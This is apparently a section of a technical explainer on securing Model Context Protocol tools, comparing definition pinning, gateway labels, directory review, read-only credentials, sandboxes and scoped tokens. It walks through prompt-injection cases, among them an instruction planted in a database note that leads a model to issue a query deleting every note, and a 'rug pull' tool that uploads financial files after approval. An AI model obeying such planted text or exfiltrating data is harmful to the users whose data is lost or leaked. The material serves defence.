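*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader design in which a registry verifies users, agents and servers, and both ends of a connection prove their identity. The Model Context Protocol has no agreed format for either approach, and its security group still lists attestation and admission as topics for discussion.

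### Pinning the approved definition

A client can detect changes to a tool's definition after the user approves it by pinning the definition. When the user approves the definition, the client computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash and asks the user for approval again if the hash has changed. Package managers already pin the software they install, and *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that clients must do the same for tool definitions. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a proposal to add such fingerprints to the protocol (SEP-1766) was still open in May 2026.

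The result depends on what the client includes in the hash. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 tried eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. The table shows the results when the client ignored differences in field order and schema organization.

| What the client hashes | Harmful changes detected | Harmless changes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
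| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Every field the protocol's library defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The whole definition as received | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |

The author chose the eight changes, so the scores do not predict how often a pin would catch a real attack. But they show that hashing only the name and description misses a change in a tool's label from "destructive" to "read-only". None of the methods caught the eighth change, because that tool's schema pointed to a separate document and only that document changed.

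The client can also check the pin only when it fetches the list, and the server suggests how long the client may keep its copy. In a simulation by jkelly-dev1 with a call every 30 seconds, a client that accepted the server's suggestion of five minutes made nine calls before it detected a change. A client that capped the period at one minute made one call before detecting it, and a client that fetched the list before every call made none. The client should also tie the pin to the server's address or the command that starts it, because an impostor can copy the name and the definition.

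A pin can show that a tool's definition has not changed, but it can't show that the definition was ever true. It also misses changes in the code, which is not part of the definition. *ETDI* (2025) describes a wallpaper tool that, after the user approves it, starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the tool's definition stays the same, so does its hash. *MCP-38* lists this as one form of the rug pull, alongside an attacker compromising a software package that the server depends on.

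For local servers, a distributor can pin the code as well. Docker ties each server it builds for its catalog to a specific version of the source code and uses AI agents to review incoming changes. A user then knows which code is running, but still relies on the review to find any harmful behavior in it. A remote server's operator can replace the code without the client detecting the change.

### Labels from an operator or a gateway

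An organization that has examined a server can write its own labels and ignore the server's. It can do this in a gateway, a program that relays all traffic between the organization's clients and outside servers. Suppose the security team finds that `get_report` now overwrites saved files but is still labeled "read-only". The gateway could change the label to "destructive" before passing the tool list on. Codex CLI, which uses annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval, would then ask, with no change to its own code.

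This works only if staff cannot connect to servers without going through the gateway. Someone also has to examine each tool, and examine it again whenever it changes. Automated scanning takes less work. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for this kind of gateway, includes a scanner that checks tool definitions for hidden instructions and for changes made after approval. But a scanner that reads only definitions still relies on text the server supplies.

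### What app directories require

Directories of approved servers spread the cost of review over many users. OpenAI and Anthropic both require annotations, but their checks differ.

Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers submit test cases and a written justification of why each tool's annotations match its behavior. OpenAI may also run automated scans or manual reviews. It calls wrong or missing annotations a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection in which OpenAI asked for every annotation to be "explicitly set to true or false (not null)".

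OpenAI also defines some labels more strictly than the protocol's schema does. It counts a tool that sends messages nobody can take back as destructive, and it does not count a tool that writes logs as read-only. The schema, by contrast, allows an email tool to be truthfully labeled non-destructive. But the same field now has two meanings, and other clients of the server cannot tell which one its author used.

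Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and a read-only or destructive label, as applicable. In Claude, read-only tools can run without a prompt for each call, but destructive tools always trigger one. Anthropic rejects tools that mix reading and writing, so an author must put a deletion in a separate tool and cannot hide it inside a general-purpose one. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* reports that missing annotations account for 30% of rejections.

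By default, Anthropic scans a submission automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for "Verified" review. Anthropic says tools run the same way in Community and Verified connectors, so a read-only label can remove a prompt even if no reviewer has tried the tool.

Hands-on testing has limits too. A tester with a demo account could run `get_report` and check whether any notes had disappeared or changed. That would catch an outdated label from an honest author, but not a server that sends copies elsewhere or changes its behavior after the review. Neither company's requirements describe a test for such hidden behavior.

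After publication, OpenAI regularly fetches the tool list again. If a definition has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. OpenAI says it retains "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", so new code takes effect at once. Delaying the new definition protects users from an unreviewed safe label but can also delay a warning. If the author of `get_report` adds the overwriting and correctly changes the label to "destructive", users may have the new code with the old "read-only" label until the update passes. A directory could avoid this by applying warning labels immediately and holding back only the safe ones.

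### A "read-only" database tool

Enforcement makes it possible to limit harm without finding out whether a label is true. Suppose a company keeps its notes in a database and runs a server with an `execute_sql` tool that it has labeled read-only. The server logs in to the database with an account that has permission to read the notes and nothing else. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the notes:

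1. The model follows the instruction and writes a query that deletes every note.
2. The client sees the read-only label and forwards the call without a prompt.
3. The server passes the query to the database.
4. The database checks the account's permissions and refuses.

With an ordinary account, the database would have deleted the notes at step 4. The read-only account stops the deletion whether the cause is a misled model, a mistake in the server or a dishonest author, because the database enforces the limit and the server's code cannot override it.

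An administrator has to check that the account has no access to stored functions that write with someone else's permissions, and that the server doesn't hold another credential, such as an administrator's password left in a configuration file.

A read-only account also doesn't keep the notes secret. To prevent the server from sending them elsewhere, the company can block it from connecting to anything except the database and the client.

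| Event | Ordinary account | Read-only account | Read-only account and restricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misled model tries to delete the notes | Notes lost | Database refuses | Database refuses |
| An update to the server adds a write by mistake | Notes changed | Database refuses | Database refuses |
| The server tries to send the notes to a stranger | Notes leaked | Notes leaked | Network blocks it |
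| A misled model reads the notes and sends them through another server | Notes leaked | Notes leaked | Notes leaked |

In the last case, the server returns the notes to the client as it should, and the leak happens afterwards. Only a control on the client or on the other server could stop it.

For users who need to change notes, the company can run a second copy of the server with an account that can write, and have the client prompt the user before every call to it. Queries through the first copy then need no prompt to guard against deletion. Each copy can also carry an accurate label.

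### Sandboxes and authorization scopes

The same approach works for files and online accounts. It is most important for a local server, which can do damage without a tool call. The Model Context Protocol's security policy warns that the channel connecting such a server to the client "is not a sandbox".

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying it access to any files or networks it does not need. It also recommends passing outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specified addresses.

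Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes controls planned for the Windows server registry. Publishers would have to sign their code, declare the privileges their servers need and keep tool definitions fixed while the server runs, and the servers would undergo security testing. Microsoft's containment, now in preview, runs a server under a separate user account that by default has no access to the user's files. But the server can still reach the internet, and permission to read files applies to the client, not to a single server. If a user lets a notes server read their documents, a weather server in the same client can read them too and could send them anywhere.

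An access token with a narrow scope, meaning a short list of permitted actions, limits access to an online account the way the read-only login limits access to a database. The NSA blames blanket access for the danger described earlier, that GitHub's server could copy private repositories into public ones. A token limited to one repository would have prevented this copying.

### Where enforcement stops

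A label can be enforced only at a checkpoint that the server's operator does not control. Suppose an outside company runs a server that searches the user's Gmail. Google holds the mail and checks the token on every request. If the token only permits reading, the company cannot delete a message, but it can still keep copies of everything it reads.

The protection is weaker if the remote server holds the data. The operator of an online notes service, for example, does not need the user's token to change its own database. The service may offer a "read" scope, which can stop a misled model from calling `delete_note` and may catch a mistake in one tool. But the operator's own software checks the scope, so it protects against a malicious operator no better than the label does. A sandbox on the user's machine cannot help, and a network filter can only block the service or let the data through. The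 user's remaining protection is to choose which notes to store there and what to send.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Whom or what one has to trust | Main cost | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested admission | The signer, and whoever chose the accepted keys | Managing keys; most servers have no attestation | Impostors and unapproved servers, but not an approved server that lies |
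| List of permitted tools | Whoever wrote the list | Useful tools may be unavailable | Calls to unlisted tools, including calls by a misled model |
| Pinned definition | The first approval | New prompts after harmless edits | A server that changes its definitions but not one that changes only its code |
| Pinned code | The review of that version | Updates wait for review | Unreviewed changes to local servers |
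| Operator's or gateway's label | The organization's reviewers | Repeated examination of every tool | Mistaken or false labels that the reviewers notice |
| Directory review | The directory's tests | Work for developers and reviewers | Missing labels and visible mistakes; weak against hidden behavior |
| Sandbox and network limits | The operating system and its configuration | Setup; some tools stop working | Damage by local servers, whether from malice, mistakes or a misled model |
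| Restricted credential or token | The system that checks it, and whoever set the permissions | Separate credentials for reading and writing | Forbidden actions in that system, whatever the cause, but not leaks of data the tool may read |
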